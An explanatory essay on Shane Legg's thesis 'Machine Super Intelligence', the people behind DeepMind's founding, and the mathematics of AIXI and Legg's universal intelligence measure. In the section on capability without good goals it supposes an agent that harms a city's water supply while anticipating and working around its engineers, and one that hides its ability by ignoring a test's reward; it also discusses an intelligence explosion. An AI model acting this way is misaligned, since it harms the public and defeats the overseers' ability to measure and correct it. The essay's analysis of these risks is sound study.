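# Shane Legg's thesis on machine superintelligence and the founding of DeepMind

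## The people, the institutions and the dates

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who founded the London AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and it is now Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI laboratories in the world. Legg is its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, as opposed to a system built for one task.

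On 17 June 2008, two years before DeepMind was founded, the University of Lugano in Switzerland accepted Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Most of it is mathematics about ideal agents that no real computer could run. In the last few pages, Legg urges people to prepare for machines more intelligent than themselves well before anyone can build one. DeepMind later showed a safety orientation, and did so early for an AI company. The term covers the beliefs, institutional commitments and research through which a laboratory treats the dangers of AGI as its own responsibility. Did a thesis in theoretical computer science help to produce that orientation?

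The theory in Legg's thesis, its warning about superintelligence and the founding of DeepMind are best considered separately. The theory is universal artificial intelligence, Marcus Hutter's mathematics of agents that learn to act well in any computable environment. A person can prove theorems about such agents for years without worrying about them. The warning depends on very little of this mathematics. In 1965, decades before Hutter's theory, the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design still better machines, and Legg quotes him. DeepMind had two other founders, as well as investors and staff with their own reasons for being involved.

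The thesis may also have had little effect. Someone who already believed that AGI was coming, and that it might be dangerous, could well choose such a topic for a doctorate and later start such a company. The thesis and the company would then both come from that earlier belief. Legg's career before Lugano gives this explanation some support.

### From Auckland to Lugano

Legg studied at the University of Waikato and then at the University of Auckland, where he finished a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction in 1997. Solomonoff induction is an ideal, uncomputable method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed it in the 1960s. Hutter's theory is based on it, so Legg had been studying the main idea behind his doctorate for about a decade when he defended his thesis.

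In between he worked at Webmind, a New York start-up run by Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had wanted since his teens to build what he privately called "real AI". Webmind ran out of money in 2001, but Legg and Goertzel stayed in touch, which is how Legg came to name the field.

Legg did his doctoral research at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, near Lugano. The Italian philanthropist Angelo Dalle Molle founded it in 1988. According to SUPSI, the region's university of applied sciences, he wanted research to be free from the usual bureaucracy of universities. Since 2000 the institute has belonged jointly to SUPSI and the University of Lugano (Università della Svizzera italiana, or USI).

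Two people at IDSIA mattered most to the thesis. Hutter, a German researcher, supervised it. He had extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in the late 1990s, and by 2008 he had moved to the Australian National University. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped lead IDSIA, is best known for long short-term memory, a neural network design for handling sequences that he developed with Sepp Hochreiter. He also did his own research on fully general problem solvers, and Legg lists several of these designs as related to Hutter's. General intelligence was therefore an ordinary research subject at IDSIA, which was rare.

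The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the research through two grants. Legg thanks it warmly and remarks that many funding agencies will not support such "blue-sky research". The notice of the defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists the committee: Hutter as advisor, Schmidhuber as co-advisor, Fernando Pedone and Matthias Hauswirth from USI, and Marco Wiering of Utrecht University as external member. The university devotes six paragraphs of the notice to Hutter's theory, the definition and measurement of intelligence, the limits of computable algorithms and a new learning algorithm that Legg tested. It gives one sentence to the closing discussion, which contains Legg's warning and which it calls "a more speculative note". Legg says that this discussion was his own and had not been published before, whereas most of the other chapters grew out of papers, many of them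 written with Hutter.

In the acknowledgements of his 2008 thesis, Legg thanks colleagues from his years at IDSIA, including Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul, Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau, all four of whom later worked at DeepMind.

### Human-level AI as a fringe subject

Researchers outside IDSIA were less receptive. Legg writes that super intelligent machines were an "almost taboo" topic among researchers, which he attributes to the field's history. Early successes in the 1960s led its pioneers to make large promises. Herbert Simon, one of the most eminent, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. As that came to look less likely, funding agencies cut their support, in what became known as the AI winter. Expert systems brought a recovery in the early 1980s, but they too had disappointed by the end of the decade. Some researchers then dropped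 the label "artificial intelligence" and stressed how practical and limited their work was.

By 2008 Legg thought the mood in AI was improving. Progress in speech recognition, robotics, image processing and other areas had brought funding back, and major conferences had held workshops on "human level AI". He still considered the idea fringe, and reported that most researchers doubted they would see truly intelligent machines in their lifetimes.

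Goertzel tells much the same story from an organiser's side in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He took his doctorate in mathematics because academic AI had so little to do with what he wanted to build, and until about 2002 he thought it hopeless to look for a community. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, held a workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland. They made it free to attract the right people and covered the costs themselves. Goertzel says he fully realised there how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they did not discuss openly "because of the reputation risk". An annual conference series followed, beginning at the University of Memphis in 2008.

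It is hard to tell from this how many such researchers there were. Goertzel drew the participants from his own circle, which he calls fairly small, and he says a main goal was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He and Legg were also friends, so their accounts are not quite independent.

But some evidence comes from people with no stake in the movement. In 2006 the magazine *Skeptic* published *A.I. Gone Awry: The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Peter Kassan. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis remembered a tiny start-up working in "a very unfashionable area".

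"Taboo" is probably a little strong. A national science foundation funded Legg's research, *New Scientist* covered it in 2005, and a university gave him a degree for it. Theorems about ideal agents seem to have been acceptable, if eccentric. But researchers could damage their reputations by telling colleagues that they expected somebody to build such a machine soon.

### The name "AGI"

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of papers on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was *Real AI*, which Goertzel knew would annoy people because a chess program is real AI too. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for better ideas, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

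Goertzel did not love the phrase "artificial general intelligence" but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but that term seemed to insult the builders of existing systems by calling their work "weak". It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General intelligence" usefully recalled the g factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Still, Goertzel had reservations about all three words. "Artificial" suggested that such systems would only be tools, "intelligence" was poorly defined, and no real system will ever be completely general, though some can be more general than others.

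Goertzel has at other times split the credit between Legg and Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* has him popularising the term in 2007, the year printed in the book.

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, before Legg used it, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. That is close to the present sense. Gubrud was writing about war, and he feared that such machines, together with self-replicating factories, would set off an arms race in which each side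 felt pressure to move first. The term later became popular through a book by people who wanted to build such machines. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after he had begun to spread the term, so Legg seems to have reinvented it.

### The Singularity Institute

In these years, the people who wanted to build AGI overlapped a good deal with those who feared it, and they often met through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded this small non-profit in 2000. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. Within a few years he concluded that it would probably be disastrous unless its designers took great care, and the institute turned to promoting work on "friendly AI", his term for AI designed to reliably benefit people however capable it becomes. The institute changed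 its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

Legg called the Singularity Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" devoted to the safe development of powerful AI. It had little academic standing at the time, and Legg noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. But its 2007 conference drew Rodney Brooks, who directed the computer science and AI laboratory at MIT, Peter Norvig, the director of research at Google, Kurzweil, and the investor Peter Thiel. Legg took the calibre of the speakers as a sign that people were beginning to treat the issue seriously. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people accept invitations for many reasons, and Brooks later became a prominent sceptic about the dangers of superintelligence.

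The institute's use of work from Lugano is better evidence of influence. The institute listed a work by Hutter among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was examining whether the theory of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. So by 2008, people besides Legg had already connected Hutter's mathematics with concerns about machine safety.

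The institute's concerns spread more widely than its vocabulary. Goertzel, one of its advisers, told Muehlhauser, who was then running it, that the term "Friendly AI" was unlikely to catch on among academic or industry researchers. He added that futurists associated the institute with a somewhat narrow set of views. A company that hoped to recruit from university departments had some reason to describe the same concerns in other words.

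### London

Legg also worked as a postdoctoral researcher in finance at Lugano before he moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, set up the unit in 1998, and it is named after the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which funds it. Its researchers build mathematical theories of how brains learn and perceive, and many of them also work on machine learning. The unit was a sensible choice for Legg, who had just written that studying the brain was one plausible route to machine intelligence, and he met Hassabis there.

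Hassabis, a Londoner, had been a chess prodigy, a successful video game designer in his teens and the head of his own games studio before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. Suleyman, the third founder, had worked as a consultant on conflict resolution and was not a scientist. He had left Oxford without a degree and helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. He knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother. When Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019, Hassabis credited him in the company's announcement with helping to get it started and with its joint projects with Google on energy use and health care.

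Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes a talk Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010, when he was 34 and months from founding a company to build AGI. Hassabis told the audience he would be talking about different approaches to building AGI, but he stalled before saying "AGI". Hodson writes that it was as though Hassabis had just noticed he was stating his ambition out loud. The pause may have been ordinary stage fright, of which Hodson saw other signs.

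### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Legg finishes his master's thesis in Auckland. Gubrud writes of "artificial general intelligence". |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute. |
| 2001 | Webmind closes. |
| About 2002 | Legg suggests the term AGI to Goertzel. |
| About 2004 | Legg begins his doctoral research at IDSIA. |
| 2006 | Goertzel and Klein hold the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda. |
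| 17 June 2008 | Legg defends *Machine Super Intelligence* in Lugano. |
| August 2010 | Hassabis speaks on AGI in San Francisco. |
| Autumn 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind; the usual founding date is 15 November, a few weeks after they registered the company. |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. The *Financial Times* puts the price at £400 million. |

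## What the thesis means by a super intelligent machine

Legg defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses this as a formula. For most of the thesis, he uses "super intelligent" for the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score. That agent is AIXI, which Hutter developed by extending Solomonoff induction. This sense is stricter than the usual one of a machine much cleverer than any human, and it involves no comparison with humans.

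### Solomonoff induction

Legg introduces two old principles by asking what number comes after 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people answer 9, because they recognise the odd numbers. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits all four numbers, and its fifth value is 33. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, so 33 remains possible, but 9 is more likely under Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

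Bayes' rule makes this kind of reasoning numerical. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, which goes up or down according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Suppose a coin is fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with a prior of one third each. After four heads in a row, the probability that it is double-headed is 16/17. The choice of prior is open to doubt, because there are infinitely many hypotheses about the world and they cannot all have the same positive probability, so the equal priors that seem natural for three kinds of coin are impossible there.

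Solomonoff got his prior from a computer. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from coin flips. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a given program by coin flips, so short programs carry the most weight. In Legg's example, a program that prints 1s forever takes one short line of code. A program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so the string of 1s has a far higher prior. Still, every sequence that some program can print has a prior above zero, in keeping with Epicurus's principle of keeping all hypotheses that fit the data.

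To predict the next bit, one compares the prior of the string so far followed by a 0 with that of the same string followed by a 1. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method learns very fast. Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution μ, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 × K(μ). For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 35, however long the sequence.

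Nobody can calculate M(x) exactly. Doing so requires knowing which programs print x, and some programs run for a very long time, or forever, without printing anything useful. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards the true value, but there is no way to know how far below it the estimate still is.

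### From prediction to action: AIXI

A predictor's guesses have no effect on what happens next. Hutter added actions to turn the predictor into an agent. In the set-up Legg describes, the agent repeatedly sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. This is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error from a reward signal.

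One of Legg's examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up, observes how the coins land, and gets a reward of 1 if it was right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, guessing none or two may be better, and an agent that does not know the bias has to learn it as it plays.

If a designer knew the true environment μ, the best action would follow from a brute-force search through all possible futures. Hutter's idea was to replace the unknown μ with ξ, a mixture of all computable environments in the style of Solomonoff's prior. The action that AIXI takes at step t is

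aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(xₜ…xₘ | history, aₜ…aₘ), as m → ∞

Here a stands for an action, r for a reward, and x for a perception, which is an observation together with its reward. The formula is easier to read from right to left:

- ξ(…) is the probability of a particular run of future perceptions, given the history so far and the agent's planned actions. Each environment ν in the mixture starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and loses influence if it predicted the history badly.
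- γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ is the total reward along that future. The discounts γ set how much later rewards count. In one of Legg's examples, an agent settles for 0.5 at every step, while another averages 0.1 for 90 steps and then gets 1 forever. The second does better only if each step's reward counts for more than about 99.1% of the one before.
- Each Σ adds up the results over everything the environment might send back at that step, which gives an expected value.
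- Each max picks the best action at a later step, on the assumption that the agent will go on choosing well.
- The argmax picks the first action of the best plan. At the next step the agent does the whole calculation again with a longer history.
- The limit m → ∞ extends the planning indefinitely far into the future.

AIXI is even further from being a usable program than Solomonoff induction. The agent must compute ξ and also search a number of futures that grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. Jan Leike, a later student of Hutter's, proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no program can settle on AIXI's choices, even if it can keep revising its answers forever. A program that can keep revising can, however, settle on behaviour whose expected reward is as close to AIXI's as one likes.

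### What Hutter proved, and what he did not

By 2008 Hutter had two main results about how well AIXI performs. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This is a modest claim, and Hutter describes it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a necessary condition for optimality.

The other result is about learning. Hutter proved that if some agent can eventually do as well in a class of environments as if it had known the true environment from the start, a universal agent built for that class will eventually do as well too.

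The condition matters because in some environments no agent can learn in time. Legg gives the example of an agent facing two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward forever, the other leads to none, and the agent can't go back. An agent that has to learn from experience can only guess, and a correct guess would have been wrong if the doors were swapped.

In his third chapter, Legg lists environments in which learning does work. They include classification problems, bandits (choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts), and a broad class called ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and no mistake is permanent. He uses their variety to support his claim that AIXI is super intelligent.

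Hutter had not proved that the learning is fast, and Legg shows with another example that no such proof is possible in general. In the example, one of about a million buttons gives a reward. Specifying that button takes only 20 bits, but any agent would have to press about half a million buttons on average to find it. So no bound like Solomonoff's exists for agents that act, which Legg considers a significant weakness of the theory.

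The learning theorem covers an agent whose mixture contains only the environments in the class. Legg writes at one point as though it also applied to AIXI, but AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so the theorem does not apply to it without further assumptions.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how AIXI can fail. AIXI's mixture of possible environments depends on which universal computer is used to measure program length. They constructed a computer that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy, but gives no further reward after the agent departs from it. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, and never collects the evidence that departing would have been harmless. With this "dogmatic prior", AIXI may get only a third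 of its predictions right in a simple bit-prediction task, which is worse than guessing at random.

Pareto optimality is also too weak a standard, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including doing nothing, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment gives the policy more reward, so no rival can do at least as well everywhere. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

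Making the agent explore more is a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts on it for a while. But exploration can be dangerous where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to have extremely bad results.

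So Legg had weaker grounds in 2008 for calling AIXI super intelligent than he thought. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still be a good ideal to compare real systems with, given a sensible choice of universal computer, but they found no way to say which choices are sensible.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg first argued that AIXI is extremely intelligent, then used the theory behind it to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that was not tied to particular senses, goals or hardware. IQ was unsuitable because it ranks a person against other people, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They adopted rewards partly because a test subject may not understand instructions, which is also why animal researchers use food with rats.

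The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

where π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. Legg caps this total at 1 in every environment, which removes the need for discounts. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simpler environments.

A toy example with only three environments, of 2, 3 and 5 bits of complexity, shows how the weights work. These numbers are invented, since nobody can compute K in general. A specialist gets full reward in the 5-bit environment and none in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in the 2-bit and 3-bit environments and poorly in the 5-bit one.

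| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Score | | | about 0.03 | about 0.22 |

The generalist scores about seven times as much as the specialist, and more than two thirds of its score comes from the simplest environment. Legg gives the real example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which would score below a program that can only learn to continue 0000… or 1111…. He concedes that this is counterintuitive, but he thinks the measure captures something about the history of AI, where researchers had turned from simple general systems to increasingly specialised ones and so had gone backwards by this standard.

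Legg gives simple environments more weight because he wants to reward an agent for making the best use of its evidence, even if that sometimes ends badly. He describes a game in which a stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the player the note, until the thirteenth, when it gets the player shot. A sensible player will have spotted the pattern by then and will say "yes" and die, while a less intelligent one might say "no" and survive. Over many environments, with the simple ones counting most, the sensible player should do better.

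AIXI, adjusted to work without discounts, gets the highest possible score by construction, because the measure is expected reward under the mixture that AIXI maximises. Its top ranking is therefore no evidence that the measure captures intelligence. The ranking of simple agents is better evidence. An agent that acts at random scores lower than one that remembers which actions brought reward after each observation. A longer memory usually raises the score, and so does looking further ahead. In one of Legg's games, an agent can collect a tiny reward at the bottom of a playground slide, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, so it collects less than one that looks further ahead.

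The choice of universal computer is a problem here too, because it determines the complexities. If a different computer swapped the figures for A and C, so that A took 5 bits and C took 2, the specialist would score 0.25 and the generalist about 0.13. Legg knew about the problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the computer was simple. Peter Dayan, who directed the Gatsby Unit, suggested letting an agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next, so that it could adapt to the computer's biases.

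Legg's expectation does not hold in general. Leike and Hutter proved that some universal computer gives AIXI almost the lowest possible score, and that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some universal computer gives it almost the highest. They regard the computers in their proofs as unnatural. Yet one of these computers can run an ordinary computer's programs with only about ten extra bits, so translating programs can be easy even for an "unnatural" computer. The scores are meaningful only once someone has chosen a computer, and nobody has found a principled way to choose one.

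### Limits on computable predictors

In his fifth chapter, Legg asks how close a real program could come to this ideal. He concentrates on predicting sequences, since an agent has to predict the results of its actions, explicitly or not, to choose well. He allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

Even so, no predictor that a computer could run is universal. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every bit of the program's output wrong, although the program is barely longer than the predictor.

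A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits. Otherwise the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also proved that such predictors exist, and that their complexity need only be slightly above n bits. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a long random string repeated forever is complex, but a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict it correctly.

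Legg then proved that beyond some level of n, nobody can show mathematically that any particular predictor has this power. He considered a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence up to n bits, and then prints that predictor. The program is short, because apart from a fixed part it only has to contain the number n. If it succeeded, it would be a short description of a predictor that cannot have one, so for large n no such proof exists. The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Legg estimates that the limit begins at an n of around 1,000.

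In the notice of his defence, Legg concluded that "simple but extremely powerful artificial intelligence algorithms are impossible". That is correct in his technical sense of "simple". The theorem rules out a very short formula for general intelligence that a computer could run, but not a program of ordinary size. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or about two lines of text, and a predictor with a complexity of a million bits would fit on an old floppy disk.

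The sequences that cause the difficulty are also extremely slow to compute. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. That predictor would itself be too slow to be practical, but the result suggests that anyone hoping to scale AIXI down should look for efficient ways to predict sequences that take little computation to generate, rather than try to predict every sequence up to some complexity. Nobody knew how best to describe this class of easily generated sequences. Legg expected that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental, because the theory would get too complicated to analyse.

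The attempts Legg knew of to scale down AIXI either needed impossible amounts of computing or handled only very small games. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes universal AI as the best current understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit, but says that more realistic versions of AIXI are still impractical and that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

### Human-level AI and consciousness

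Legg's scale does not specify where human ability falls. He thought people should do well in simple environments, but he did not know how they would manage in complex ones. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so he wondered whether some learning algorithms might already compare well with people on such a general test, a question only experiments could settle.

Human-level AI, by contrast, is measured against people. Leike defines it as a machine that can learn to do every task humans can do, at least as well as they do. Such a machine could still be far below AIXI. Legg also makes this comparison with people in his last chapter, where he discusses machines that surpass human intelligence and might actually be built. He therefore uses "super intelligent" both for an ideal agent at the top of a mathematical scale and for a possible machine well beyond humans.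 He proves many things about the ideal agent, but showing that the machine is possible or likely takes separate arguments.

The definition does not require consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. If such a machine could succeed in a wide range of environments, Legg writes, "we simply do not care" how it does so. He gives much the same answer to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that answers questions in Chinese without understanding them. Legg does not deny that understanding, emotion and consciousness exist, but they are relevant to his purpose only if they measurably improve an agent's performance.

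### Capability without good goals

The definition does not require good goals either. In AIXI's equation, the reward r comes from outside, and the agent maximises whatever the reward measures. Some critics objected that an agent unable to choose its goals is not really intelligent. Legg replied that people may not be so different, since an ambition to become a scientist or a rock star could serve a fixed biological drive for status. He thought this was probably good for machines, because "we want to be the ones defining what the machine's primary objective is".

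This leaves open what people will choose and whether the reward will measure it. An agent could control a city's water supply and get more reward the more people fall ill. If it is very good at finding the weak points in the system, anticipating what the engineers will do and working around them, its expected reward in that environment will be close to the maximum. This adds to its intelligence score just as success at curing people would.

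Reversing the reward, so that the agent gains when people stay well, changes the environment's program only slightly, so the new environment has nearly the same complexity and weight. An agent near the top of the scale would generally have to be good at both tasks. A high score therefore means, in part, that the agent could do great harm if harm were rewarded. Leike and Hutter use the same kind of reversal, replacing every reward r with 1 − r, to show that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. The replacement turns an agent that perfectly avoids reward into one that perfectly seeks it.

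But if the agent wants to poison people for its own reasons and ignores the reward, it might score badly on the measure, however capable and dangerous it is. Legg discusses a harmless version of this, a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He says the tester should give the child a reason to try, perhaps a bribe. That works if the tester knows the child is bored. A tester who knew nothing about the poisoner's aims could easily mistake its lack of interest in the reward for a lack of ability.

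## The warning in the last chapter of the thesis

In his last chapter, which he had not published before, Legg turns from the ideal agent to machines that people might actually build. He argues only that nobody can rule such machines out, and that their consequences would be so large that people should start thinking about them now. He does not try to prove that anyone will succeed, and he gives his predicted dates elsewhere. More than nine of the chapter's 14 pages cover whether such machines are possible and how people might build them, and about two cover whether building them is a good idea.

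### Machines beyond human intelligence

Legg first responds to people who think a machine could never be intelligent. Some say a machine cannot surpass its maker, and he points to programs that beat their own programmers at chess and backgammon. Others say the human mind has something special that machines lack, such as a non-physical consciousness. Legg calls this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things depend on a force outside physics. He notes that people have often credited God or magic with things that scientists later explained.

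If the brain is a physical machine, Legg argues, it is unlikely to be the best one possible. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts. A large supercomputer in 2008 could fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and use 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much power. He also compares axons, the fibres that carry signals between brain cells, with the wires on a microchip:

| | Axon | Chip wire in 2008 | Advantage of the wire |
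|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | about 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Frequency | a few hundred hertz at most | 4 billion hertz | about 20 million times higher |

Legg gives the speed of a signal in a wire as the speed of light in a vacuum, which is too high because signals on a chip travel much more slowly. But he only concludes that engineers could improve on axons by "at least a few orders of magnitude", which leaves plenty of room for error.

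A bigger objection is that speed and size are not intelligence. A pocket calculator is faster than any person at arithmetic and understands nothing, and the power figures could just as well show how efficient the brain is. Legg replies that machines could improve on the brain's algorithms too. They could store information exactly, use a specialised method for each kind of problem, and copy knowledge from one machine to another instead of teaching it. He adds that machines already fly higher and move faster than any animal, and sees no reason for intelligence to be different. That analogy is weak, because height and speed are simple quantities that engineers knew how to increase.

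Speed matters once a machine can do the work. If a program could do a good scientist's job a thousand times faster, it would do a thousand years of that scientist's thinking in a year. So the hardware figures support Legg's claim that the human brain is not the upper limit. They offer little guidance on how to build the first such program, and he concedes that building it could be beyond human ability.

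### Three ways to build one

The route closest to the rest of the thesis is to scale down AIXI. Legg's sixth chapter came out of an effort of this kind, which produced a useful result but was still very far from a universal agent. The chapter concerns temporal-difference learning, in which a program estimates how much reward each situation will lead to and corrects the estimate as it goes. Programmers normally tune the size of the corrections by hand. Hutter derived a formula that sets it automatically, and Legg tested it. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid of 70 squares with a "wind" blowing it off course. The new method learned slightly more slowly at first than a standard one, Sarsa(λ), but had collected more reward by the end of 50,000 steps.

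Others were arguing about how much computing a scaled-down AIXI would need. In *AGI Mail-archiv*, a mailing-list archive on Hutter's website, one writer complains that such methods spend computing time trying every other possible program before reaching the best one. Another replies that the computation needed grows slowly enough in practice to allow human-level AGI on ordinary chips, but offers only a personal estimate.

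Legg argues that brain simulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence, because it is enough to reproduce the basic units of the brain faithfully and connect them correctly. He concentrates on the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language, planning and most perception. It has nearly the same layered structure throughout, which suggests that one learning method does many jobs. In one experiment, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the region that normally handles hearing, and vice versa. Each region learned to process its new input.

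Legg roughly estimates the computing power required. The human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a cell can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10^16 operations per second. The fastest computer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, could perform 10^15. A group at IBM had already simulated a network of 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, about the scale of a mouse's cortex, at one seventh of real speed. Simulating a human cortex in real time would take about 14,000 times as much computing power as that simulation, by these figures.

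The calculation assumes that one synapse handling one signal counts as one operation. Legg reports that researchers who study the brain's molecules tend to think the true figure is much higher. He replies that if the estimate is 100 times too low, a fast enough computer will arrive only ten years later. At that rate of progress, even an estimate a million times too low would mean a delay of only 30 years. But his reply covers only computing power. Legg explains that no instrument could show which cells in a sizeable area of brain were firing, when, and how they were connected, and there was no comparable trend from which to predict when one would.

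The third route is artificial evolution, in which a program generates many candidate agents, keeps the better ones and varies them. Natural evolution took about 4 billion years, but Legg notes that about 3 billion of those passed before multicellular life appeared, and programmers could skip that stage by giving the agent a virtual body. Natural evolution also selects for spreading genes, whereas programmers could select directly for intelligence. Legg proposes doing this with the universal intelligence measure, starting with trivial problems and slowly adding harder ones. He admits that nobody knew how well this would work, and that it might still require far too much computing power. His most ambitious suggestion is to use a worldwide network of volunteers' computers, like the one that had given 2 million years of computer time to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

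An agent can score highly on the proposed measure without having good goals, so evolution might produce a very capable agent with the wrong aims. Legg does not mention this danger. He does warn that a "deceptive" measure of success can make simple problems practically unsolvable, but he means this as an engineering difficulty.

Legg's argument requires only one of his three routes to work. If each had a 5% chance of success within some period, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 14%. These numbers are invented, and the routes are not independent, since all of them get easier as computers improve. Legg gives no numbers because he thinks the chances are too hard to estimate. He says only that "it is not obvious that they will all fail". He did not pick out the method that later worked best, but his argument did not depend on doing so. His discussion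 of theoretical breakthroughs includes artificial neural networks, the basis of the strongest later AI systems, as one item in a list of techniques that might suddenly advance.

### The intelligence explosion

Legg is much more confident about what would follow the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine. He writes that someone would "for sure" soon build a much larger and more powerful one. He then quotes Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

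Legg conflates two predictions here, that people will spend more money on a design once they see it works, and that the machine will improve the design itself. Good's argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human being, whereas Legg starts with the first machine to show general intelligence, which might be no cleverer than a child. The larger version would have to be much better than the first to match Good's machine, and Legg gives no evidence that it would be.

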